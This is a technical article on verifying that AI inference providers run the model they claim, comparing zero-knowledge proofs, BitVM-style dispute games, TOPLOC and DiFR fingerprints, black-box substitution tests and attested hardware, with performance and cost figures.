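After the operator has committed to the matrices, the user picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. A random number r gives the weights 1 − r and r. With r = 2, combining the rows of A gives −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). With r = 3, combining the columns of B gives −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10). Combining the rows and columns of C in the same way gives 100. If C is correct, this has to equal

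5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

The sum-check protocol confirms such a sum without adding up its terms. The operator writes each pair as a straight line that takes the first value at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The lines are 5 + x and 8 + 2x, and their product is

g(x) = (5 + x)(8 + 2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x²

The operator sends the three coefficients. The user confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, picks another random number, say 4, and uses the coefficients to compute g(4) = 144. This matches the product of the two lines' values at 4, which are 9 and 16. The operator proves the 9 and the 16 from its commitments, since each is a weighted sum of the entries of A or B.

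If the operator had claimed that the last entry of C was 51, the combination would have been 106, and the operator would have had to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the false claim would go undetected only if the user happened to pick one of those points. Solberg draws these random numbers from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the chance of that is negligible.

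The protocol saves nothing on a sum of two terms, but it saves a great deal on large matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sum has 4,096 terms and each round halves it, so the user checks 12 short polynomials instead of 69 billion multiplications. The operator's extra work is also modest. It grows in proportion to the size of the matrices, more slowly than the work of multiplying them, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of the operator's earlier messages, so the operator can produce the whole proof on its own.

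### Lookup tables for nonlinear functions

A neural network also uses functions such as exponentials and square roots, which take many additions and multiplications to express. Developers replace each function with a table of every allowed input and its output. The operator proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

LogUp, the method Solberg uses, checks a huge number of lookups at once. It turns each pair into a single number and compares two sums:

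Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

Here the f are the pairs the operator used, the t are the rows of the table, and m counts how often each row was used. α is a random number chosen after the operator has committed to everything else. If the table contains 3, 4 and 5 and the operator looks up 3, 3 and 5, both sides equal 2/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5). If the operator uses 6, the left side gains a term that the right side lacks, and the sums differ for almost every α.

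This check can also fail through wraparound. If an operator used the same false pair exactly p times, those uses would add p/(α − f) to the left side, which is zero in the field, so the check would miss them. Solberg's proof for a text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times the prime p, so it splits them into groups smaller than p.

Multiplying by the weights usually takes most of the time in ordinary inference, but it can take only a small share of the time in a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proofs for texts of 512 tokens on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Multiplying by the weights took 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds total, while softmax took 56% to 64% of the time. Softmax works on every pair of tokens, so its share grows with the length of the text. In a small test by *NanoZK* (2026), making and opening the commitments took half of the prover's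 time, and running the model took less than 4%.

### What quantization changes about the claim

A proof of this kind shows that the integer version of a model produced the answer, but shows nothing about the 16-bit model that the developers converted. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. If the disagreements were independent, the two versions would probably write different text within five tokens.

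The integer models' answers differ from the originals' more in wording than in quality. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An integer version may therefore be as useful as the original, but it is a different model, so its accuracy has to be tested separately. The operator must also serve the integer version to everyone who may ask for a proof, because the operator cannot prove an answer generated by the 16-bit model.

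In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving answers from models that run in their usual formats, including BF16, on unmodified serving software. Yao and colleagues had argued that a proof of ordinary GPU inference must either fix the order of the arithmetic or accept a range of results, and that no existing framework could do either. Song appears to accept a range, since the tests count false rejections, of which there were none in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. If so, the difficulties of choosing a tolerance return. The method is also slow so far, with a proof for Qwen3-0.6B taking 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not finished the argument that the fastest version hides the weights.

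### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

Early systems could prove inference only for toy models. Conway and colleagues cite a language model with one million parameters that took around 80 minutes to prove. zkLLM raised the limit to 13 billion parameters in 2024 by combining sum-checks with lookup tables and a special method for attention. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, handled the much smaller GPT-2 using only an ordinary processor. The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with results from two November 2026 systems.

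| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 1.5 |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 2.9 |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 | 110 |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 44 |

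Sable's rate comes from proving a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. FlashProve is a prototype by Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. One GPU can handle its model because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company Attestable launched with integer matrix multiplication and a limit of 16,000 tokens.

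Proofs take more time per token for short texts. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software on GPT-2 with only 16 tokens and took 104 seconds, or 6.5 seconds per token, compared with about a third of a second per token in the table. The hardware and precision also differ, but part of the gap probably comes from work that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Xia and colleagues found, in proofs of fine-tuning, that opening the commitments to the weights took nearly as long for 64 tokens as for 2,048.

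These results contradict the common estimate that proving a program's execution takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it. Arun and colleagues gave that estimate in early 2025, citing a 125-million-parameter network that took over a minute to prove. It was already too high for larger models. A forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes about 53 trillion operations, and an A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second in 16 bits. The plain run therefore takes at least 0.17 seconds. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove it, which is at most about 4,700 times as long.

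By late 2026 the multiple was below 100. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). FlashProve's comparison is more demanding because its baseline is vLLM, which many providers use. Solberg's baseline is a serving engine written for the integer model, and a faster engine would raise the multiple.

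The multiple measures how much GPU time the operator spends, not how long the user waits. In Solberg's baseline, the GPU computes 4,096 tokens in about two seconds because it works on many at once. The same GPU would need more than a minute to write a single answer of that length, because it generates one token at a time and has to read about 32 GB of weights for each. The proof would therefore slightly more than double the wait. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) called proofs infeasible for interactive use of a 70-billion-parameter model because users expect replies in under a second. A service could avoid this delay by showing the answer immediately and sending the proof later.

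Memory is also less of a barrier than it seemed. Conway and colleagues expected that proving a 7-billion-parameter model would take terabytes or even petabytes of memory. The record for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B does contain about 600 billion numbers, or 2.4 TB at four bytes each. But Sable processes the model one layer at a time and recomputes values as needed, so it uses at most 188 GB of RAM in addition to the GPU's memory. FlashProve needs about 290 GB, according to Pogorelec.

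### What the new proofs leave out

FlashProve's speed figure includes every token in a 1,024-token window, most of which can be the prompt and earlier text. According to Solberg, the default proof confirms only one new token, the most likely one after that window. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if the operator cuts an answer short, the shortened answer still passes. Sable's proof covers all the generated tokens, the random sampling and the rule for when to stop.

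Sable does not hide anything. Each proof reveals a little about the committed numbers, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, or closed models checked by an auditor whom the company already trusts with the weights. FlashProve hides the weights. Its operator spends 39 minutes preparing each commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests.

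FlashProve and Sable produce larger proofs than earlier systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and got a 183 kB proof that took 2.4 seconds to check. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. An auditor can easily handle the download and the delay, but someone chatting on a phone would notice them.

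A proof also moves trust from people to software. If the program that checks proofs has a flaw, an operator who finds it can pass off any answer as genuine, and no challenger reruns the model to notice. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol.

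### Why BitVM2 needs a proof of the inference

BitVM's history lends some support to this approach, since its developers moved from disputes over a program to disputes over whether a SNARK was checked correctly. Ozmiş (2025) explains in *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* that transaction costs make most uses of BitVM unviable, and names checking zero-knowledge proofs as one of the most viable. BitVM2 and BitVM3 check only a SNARK, so an operator can use them for an AI system's answer only if it can prove the inference.

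This history reflects Bitcoin's limits more than the merits of proofs in general, since opML works on Ethereum without a proof of the inference. Bridges, BitVM's main use so far, also require proving far less than an AI service would.

The new proofs are also much too large for Bitcoin. In BitVM2, the operator has to sign the proof with Lamport signatures, which are 256 times as long as the data they sign. The signature for one of Sable's proofs would be about 36 GB, or roughly 9,000 Bitcoin blocks. The usual fix is recursion, in which the operator makes a second, smaller proof that the checking program accepted the first one. For BitVM2, the last proof in the chain would have to be a Groth16 proof, which is tiny.

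Solberg has built part of the recursive step. Checking a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 4.2 million hashes, and proving each hash takes 2.8 microseconds, so the hashing would add about 12 seconds. The rest of the second proof and the conversion to Groth16 are still missing.

If developers finish this work, challengers in a BitVM dispute will be able to check a proof in seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or the weights, provided the operator sends them the proof. The system will still need deposits and a challenge window, because Bitcoin accepts a claim unless someone objects. BitVM is useful only when a payment in bitcoin depends on the answer, since a user who just wants to know whether an answer is genuine can check the proof directly.

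### Proving only the disputed part

Since no one would dispute most answers, several designs generate a proof only when someone objects. This saves nearly all of the proving work, but it again requires a challenger who has the weights and reruns the model.

In the simplest version, the operator proves the whole inference only after a challenge, which Garg and colleagues allow for in BitVM-style protocols. If one answer in 1,000 needed a proof that took 50 times as long as the inference, the average extra work would be 5%. The operator would still have to use the integer model for every answer, or it could not defend an honest one, but honest parties would get identical results on any hardware, as in opML. Challengers would have to pay for the proofs they demand, as in BitVM2.

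Conway and colleagues suggest proving only a short stretch of the computation. With a zkVM, a simulated processor that produces a proof of what it ran, opML's smart contract could check a proof of many instructions instead of running a single one. If the whole computation has N instructions and one proof covers m of them, a search that halves the disputed range each round takes log₂(N/m) rounds. For a trillion instructions, a proof that covers a million would reduce the search from 40 rounds to 20. Comparing 15 intermediate states in each round would reduce it to 5.

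Conway and colleagues expect this could make confirmation almost instant, which seems too optimistic. Fewer rounds shorten a dispute, but most answers are never disputed, and the challenge window must still be long enough for someone to rerun the model and object. The guarantee still depends on one honest party that checks the answer, has the data and can reach the blockchain in time.

TAO's proof that a disputed result stays within the arithmetic bounds covers only one tensor operation out of thousands, and the referee does not have to run that operation. The proof establishes a weaker statement than Sable's does, and TAO still relies on an honest majority of the committee to rule on errors within the bounds.

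## The case for spot checks, fingerprints and attested hardware

A customer who suspects that an operator is running a cheaper model can rerun some of its answers and compare the results. This needs no referee, deposit or cryptographic proof, and it works well against the most likely kind of cheating. An operator that substitutes a smaller model saves little money unless it does so on a large share of requests, so a modest sample will include some of the altered answers. If 1% of answers are false, a random sample of 300 contains at least one of them about 95% of the time.

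Rerunning an answer also takes less work than producing it token by token, because the checker already has the whole text and can run the model over it in a single pass. *DiFR* puts the throughput at three to five times that of generation. But rounding differences keep most honest reruns from matching exactly, so the checker needs a measure that ignores those differences and still detects a different model.

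### TOPLOC's fingerprints

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the operator save a small fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model generates an answer. The fingerprint comes from the last hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes for each token just before it scores the candidates for the next one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 entries.

1. Every 32 tokens, the operator finds the 128 largest entries, ignoring their signs, and notes each one's position and value.
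2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic that wraps around. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With the number at which positions wrap around, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
3. The checker runs the model over the prompt and the answer in one pass, finds its own 128 largest entries, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
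4. It compares the results with its own values. With 16-bit numbers, the answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas, which hold the digits, differ too much where the exponents match.

The method uses the largest entries because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% of exponents differed among the 128 largest entries at the 2,048th token, compared with 8.5% among all 4,096 entries.

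Ong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma-2-9B on different GPUs, generating 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts. They also changed the attention kernel, the prompt and the model.

| What the operator ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The stated model, on other GPUs or with other kernels | 28 at most |
| The stated model, with a hidden instruction in the prompt | 67 at least |
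| A different model | 125 at least |

With a limit of 38, there were no false alarms and no misses, even though one of the hidden instructions merely told the model to praise tacos. This result is partly due to tuning, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at these same error figures. For Llama-2-13B, saving the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

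Quantization is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between runs in 8-bit and 16-bit floating point, and they expect to separate the two reliably only when both parties use the same hardware and attention kernel.

TOPLOC also cannot show that the stated model wrote the text. An operator could write the answer with a small model, run the large model over it once, and save valid fingerprints from that pass. The operator would still save money, since a single pass over finished text takes much less compute than generating it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say closing it would require checking how the operator picked each token.

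### DiFR's comparison under a shared seed

When a model picks tokens at random, serving programs such as vLLM add a random number, determined by the seed, to each candidate's score and choose the token with the highest total. *DiFR* describes a method, Token-DiFR, that checks this choice.

Suppose the candidates "cat" and "dog" score 5.00 and 4.80, and the seed adds 0.10 and 0.60. The totals are 5.10 and 5.40, so an honest operator returns "dog". A checker whose GPU rounds differently might get scores of 5.01 and 4.79, which also lead to "dog". If the operator had returned "cat", the checker would record a gap of 0.28, the difference between its totals for "dog" (5.39) and "cat" (5.11). Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and caps the extreme ones. More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs, so the average stays close to zero.

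A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values, as TOPLOC does. Both parties multiply the model's activations by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. The operator sends its short list, and the checker measures how far that list is from its own. This takes 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy but, like TOPLOC, cannot tell who wrote the text.

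The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each setup. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. It gives the smallest sample tested that allowed almost perfect detection with false alarms on 1% of honest samples.

| What the operator changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
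| Weights stored in 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Stored results for earlier tokens kept in 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature (randomness setting) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected | Not detected |

A checker with the same GPUs and software as the operator could also detect the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. The definition of honest operation is partly a choice. When the researchers ran the model with a different serving program, the results differed from the reference about as much as they did with the 8-bit change, so the researchers left that program out of the main analysis.

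Token-DiFR also resisted one simple attack. An operator with a quantized model can adjust the temperature until the answers have the right average likelihood under the stated model. This defeats a cruder check that measures only that average. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because the adjusted runs produced the wrong tokens for the seed.

Operators have their own reasons to cooperate. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Regular spot checks could find such errors early.

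In November 2025, the researchers checked five public providers of Llama-3.1-8B on about 500,000 tokens each. They always requested the most likely token, so they didn't need a seed. Groq was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a provider is running something different from the reference, but the provider may not be cheating.

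An operator could evade this kind of test by running the real model only for requests that always take the most likely token. A checker can test ordinary requests only if the operator lets customers set the seed and discloses how it samples. Both methods also require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model.

### Random audits with penalties

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, designed an audit for networks in which strangers run models for one another.

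1. The customer sends a signed request to a randomly chosen server, which returns the answer and its hash with a signature.
2. With a small, fixed probability, the protocol picks a second server, and the customer sends it the same request.
3. If the two hashes match, both servers get paid and the customer gets a discount.
4. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on who was dishonest. A verdict needs two-thirds of the votes, and the dishonest party pays a penalty.

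In a worked example with a penalty 150 times the cost of a run, auditing 0.735% of requests is enough to make honesty more profitable than cheating. Zhang and Wang support the design with game theory rather than experiments, so there are no measured detection or false-alarm rates. The parties need little storage because they compare only hashes, but a check takes as long as the original request. The design requires the servers to produce identical results, which Zhang and Wang achieve in the same way as opML.

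They also assume that two dishonest servers never return the same answer unless they collude. This assumption looks weak, because two servers that each secretly run Llama-2-13B instead of the 70-billion-parameter version would get the same bits from the same seed and pass the audit. A customer can avoid this by occasionally using a trusted machine as the second server.

The vote is another weak point because it relies on an honest two-thirds majority, as does the committee vote in EigenAI (the system by Alves and colleagues). A dispute game could replace the vote, since the servers' results are reproducible.

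### What customers can detect on their own

Most evidence of substitution comes from black-box tests, which use only the text a service returns. In model equality testing, a customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the test needed about ten samples per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of changes. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that the test's developers found mismatches at 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models.

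Bruckner's own test uses questions with one-word answers, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favor certain answers, and these differ enough between models to identify them. Testing 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest endpoints and misses 7.3% of false ones. Among 34 pairs of providers that advertised the same model, 10 differed by more than the test allows. The test could not distinguish one company's flagship model from an open Qwen model.

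If an auditor ran Bruckner's test on 1,000 honest endpoints, it would wrongly flag about 73. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which services to investigate further, but not for imposing a penalty.

*Real Money, Fake Models*, the reseller audit by Zhang and colleagues, tested its own methods on six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model. The fingerprint test had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions, while model equality testing had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If all 24 reseller endpoints had been honest, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one failure on average. Eleven failed, so false alarms are an unlikely explanation, although the six test endpoints covered only three models.

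At two of the three resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Customers may not notice such swaps. At one reseller, the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the two models score 44.6% and 42.9%. The difference is clear only on competition mathematics, where they score 14.4% and 3.3%. The audit also found 187 academic papers that used resellers of this kind, so some published results may describe a different model from the one they name.

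Black-box tests do much worse when the substitute is a quantized copy of the stated model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B.

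An operator can also substitute another model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that when 20% of answers came from an 8-bit copy, model equality testing flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. The more recent IRIS, by Zhang and colleagues, asks for random numbers and strings. When a different model answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it in 85% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but only for pairs of models that its questions could tell apart. A dishonest operator may also recognize published test questions and send them to the real model.

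Closed models are even harder for customers to check. *From Models to Services* points out that without a trusted copy, customers can only compare a service with its own past answers, which shows that something changed but not whether the original model was the right one. Song lists other ways an operator can save money without customers seeing it, such as cutting the reasoning budget, shortening the text the model reads, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

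### Attested hardware

Some processors support attestation, which lets a customer check what software is running. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published software.

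The attestation covers the model only if the software also hashes the weights it loads. The customer's connection must end inside the protected area, or the operator could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

Unlike spot checks, this approach covers every answer, including a single one that an operator would like to falsify, and nobody has to rerun the model. It also works for closed models, since the customer needs only a hash of the weights. However, the customer has to know what the attested software does, which usually means its source code must be public.

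The slowdown is small on current GPUs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured Llama-3-8B on an H100 and found that protection cut throughput by 15.4% for a single request, from 117 to 99 tokens per second, but by only 2.9% for 64 simultaneous requests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU, so it matters less when the GPU has more to compute.

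*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% with standard ones. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting small losses. Even with standard settings, the overhead is far smaller than that of a cryptographic proof.

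With attestation, the customer trusts the chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering. Researchers have broken that protection several times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that extracted secrets from protected areas by attaching a device to a server's memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract a root secret from an older AMD server processor. Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can produce a valid attestation for software the chip never ran.

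*TEE Anchor* notes that physical attacks are harder in well-guarded data centers. Guards protect customers against outsiders, but not against an operator that runs its own data center and already has access to the machines. They also don't stop attacks that need only software. Attestation is more convincing when the operator rents its servers from a cloud company that would gain nothing from helping it cheat.

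### When a customer needs a ruling

Many customers only want to know whether to keep using a provider. If Token-DiFR shows that the provider runs a 4-bit copy of the model, they can switch without convincing anyone else. A dispute game would add deposits, deadlines and fees but no information they need.

A ruling matters when the result affects someone who did not do the checking. For example, a smart contract may hold the payment, or the operator may stand to lose a deposit for cheating. The operator could then claim that the auditor used the wrong software, changed the prompt or made up the answer, and other people cannot tell from the auditor's score whether that is true. In a dispute game, they only have to accept one small step that the referee checks.

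A statistical score is also a poor basis for a penalty. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 audits of honest operators would produce about 10 false accusations. A dispute concerns one particular answer, but Token-DiFR usually needs thousands of tokens to detect a small change, so it may show that something is wrong with a batch of answers without showing which one is false.

Spot checks and disputes work well together, because a cheap test can decide which answers are worth disputing.

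1. The operator signs a receipt for each answer that commits to the model, the full prompt, the seed, the settings and the output. Alves and colleagues already record the seed and the rule for picking tokens in EigenAI's receipts.
2. After the operator has committed, an auditor picks answers at random and checks each with a single fast pass.
3. If an answer looks suspicious, the auditor reruns it token by token with the operator's recorded settings. This step is necessary because the fast pass rounds differently from ordinary generation, so it cannot show whether the bits should have matched.
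4. If the results still differ, the auditor opens a dispute before the challenge window closes.

In this arrangement, a false alarm in the fast check means the auditor must do one slow rerun, but it doesn't affect the operator. An auditor that still accuses an honest operator loses the dispute. If the check allowed a tolerance instead of requiring exact results, the third step would use TAO's thresholds.

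Auditors can also save work by checking only part of an answer. *Seal, Then Sample* treats this as a separate choice from how many answers to check, and warns that the unchecked part of a committed computation can still be wrong.

Attestation falls between private evidence and a ruling. Anyone can check the chip's signature, so the customer can show it to a court or a smart contract, but it is convincing only to people who trust the manufacturer. Attestation could also make BitVM2 easier to use for AI. Instead of proving the whole inference, the operator could use a SNARK to prove that it holds a valid attestation for the answer. This would take much less computation, because the proof would cover a few signature checks rather than a run of the language model. Bitcoin would then enforce a payment based on the attestation, and a stolen signing key would be enough to collect it.

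Random audits offer little protection against a rare, targeted lie. If an auditor checks 1% of answers, a single false answer has a 99% chance of escaping detection, however accurate the check is. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) proposes choosing the method for each request according to the money at stake, the exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data. Low-risk requests would rely on attested hardware, medium-risk ones on a dispute game and high-risk ones on a cryptographic proof. For the small text model BERT-Base, Virani estimates that this would cut the average Ethereum cost by 61% compared with proving every answer. Several of the paper's figures are projections. An operator might also try to disguise a valuable request as low-risk so that it gets the weakest check.

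## What it would cost to audit a large language model

One forward pass of Qwen3-8B took 485 billion arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications) in the test by Yao and colleagues. A language model does about two operations per weight for each token it processes, so the input was probably about 30 tokens long. The pass produces one new token, and each further token takes about 16 billion operations, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 16.5 trillion.

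The estimates below use this model and the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in one pass | 485 billion operations | Reported by Yao and colleagues |
| Dispute over one pass | 13 rounds, 2.16 million gas | Measured on an Ethereum test network |
| Commitment to one answer | 226,000 gas | Measured on an Ethereum test network |
| Gates per arithmetic operation | 8,000 | Estimate from published circuits |
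| GPU time for a 1,000-token answer on a busy server | 1 second | Assumption |
| GPU rental | $2 an hour | Assumption |
| Price of gas | 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether), with ether at $3,000 | Assumption |
| Share of answers that someone reruns | 5% | Example rate from Yao and colleagues |

The fees scale directly with the assumed prices. If gas costs ten times as much, so do the commitments and the disputes.

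### A circuit for one forward pass

The original BitVM needs a script for every logic gate, so the number of scripts depends on how many gates each arithmetic operation takes. *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a library by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, includes circuits for 64-bit floating-point numbers. An addition takes 15,637 gates and a multiplication takes 44,899.

Qwen3-8B ran with 32-bit numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits instead of the 53 in 64-bit numbers. An adder's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, and a multiplier's grows roughly with the square of that number. That gives about 7,100 gates for an addition and 9,200 for a multiplication, or about 8,000 on average. These circuits mix AND, XOR and NOT gates. Building them from NAND gates alone would take about three times as many gates, but a Bitcoin script can check an XOR gate about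 as easily as a NAND gate.

At 8,000 gates per operation, the forward pass takes about 3.9 quadrillion gates. A binary search over that many gates takes only 52 rounds, but the setup is a problem because the parties must exchange two 32-byte hashes for every gate, about 250 petabytes in total. Sending that over a 10-gigabit connection would take more than six years. At the rate Towns calculated for the full design, 20 GB for 24 million gates, the setup would require about 3.2 exabytes.

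The 1,000-token answer takes 34 times as much arithmetic as the single pass. The search needs only five more rounds, but the setup grows in proportion to the arithmetic, to more than 8 exabytes. The parties also need new commitments for the next answer, because revealing a secret permanently fixes the value of its bit.

Putting more work in each script, as Linus suggested, would shrink the setup. If one script checks a whole multiplication and addition, the parties commit only to the 32 bits of each result, which takes 2 KB of hashes. The setup for one pass then falls to about 500 terabytes, which would take between four and five days to transfer on the same connection. This is 500 times less data, but still far too much for a single token.

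BitVMX avoids the growth in setup because its scripts check the instructions of a processor, and a long program uses the same instructions as a short one. However, the parties have to build a chain with one hash per instruction. Each hash depends on the one before, so they cannot divide the work among cores. Even if each arithmetic operation took only one instruction, a computer that does 10 million hashes a second would need more than 13 hours for the pass and 19 days for the 1,000-token answer. BitVM2 avoids both problems, but its operator must be able to prove the inference.

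### Searching over tokens and tensor operations

A search over tensor operations covers far fewer steps than a search over gates. The graphs that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 tensor operations, and finding the disputed operation in the Qwen3-8B graph by repeated halving takes 13 rounds. For a 1,000-token answer, the parties first need 10 rounds to find the forward pass where their results diverge. The total is 23 rounds, compared with 57 for a search over gates.

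In the published measurements, disputes of 11, 12 and 13 rounds cost 1,984,400, 2,073,100 and 2,161,800 gas on Ethereum, so each round adds 88,700 gas to a fixed cost of about 1 million. If the extra rounds over tokens cost the same as rounds over tensor operations, a 23-round dispute over a 1,000-token answer would cost about 3.05 million gas, or about $9 at the assumed prices. That would be 41% more than a 13-round dispute over a single token.

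To search over tokens, each party needs its own record of the state after every token. The weights don't change during inference, so the state consists of the text so far and the stored results for earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 36 layers, or about 300 MB for 1,000 tokens in FP32. An ordinary server can keep that until the challenge window closes.

If results are exact, the parties can compare 32-byte hashes instead of these stored numbers. A client who acts as referee can also skip the halving, as in Verde. The client asks each party for 1,000 hashes, one per token, and then for up to 5,000 more, one for each tensor operation in the disputed pass. Each party's two lists total less than 200 KB, and the dispute takes two rounds instead of 23.

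### The size of the last step

A smart contract can easily check one processor instruction, but a tensor operation involves much more data. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes up 67 MB in FP32, enough to fill 17 Bitcoin blocks. Ethereum charges at least 16 gas for each nonzero byte of data, so posting the matrix would use about a billion gas, as much as 500 complete disputes. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the layer that scores the tokens needs about 2.5 GB.

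This is a problem only when the referee is a blockchain. A client with a 100-megabit connection can download 67 MB in five to six seconds and do the multiplication on a laptop. Arun and colleagues point out that the parties can split even the largest operation in most language models, the comparison of tokens in attention, into pieces that need dozens of megabytes each.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* describes a search that narrows the dispute to a layer and then to one matrix multiplication, which either runs on the blockchain or goes to a trusted verifier contract. In a large language model, that multiplication is too large to realistically run on the blockchain, which leaves the parties three other options.

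The challenger names one wrong entry in the output. That entry is a dot product of 4,096 inputs and 4,096 weights, which take up 32 KB together. Ethereum can read that much data. On Bitcoin, the operator's Lamport signatures for these numbers would take up more than 8 MB, or two blocks, so the parties would have to search the running total as well. That search takes 12 more rounds and ends at one multiplication and one addition.

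This option also requires a commitment to smaller pieces of the weights than TAO uses. TAO hashes each weight tensor as a whole, so a referee would have to read all 67 MB to confirm a single column. The model's owner could instead give each column its own leaf in the Merkle tree, and 12 hashes would then link a column to the hash of its matrix. The parties' running totals must also match exactly, which requires integer arithmetic or a fixed order of addition.

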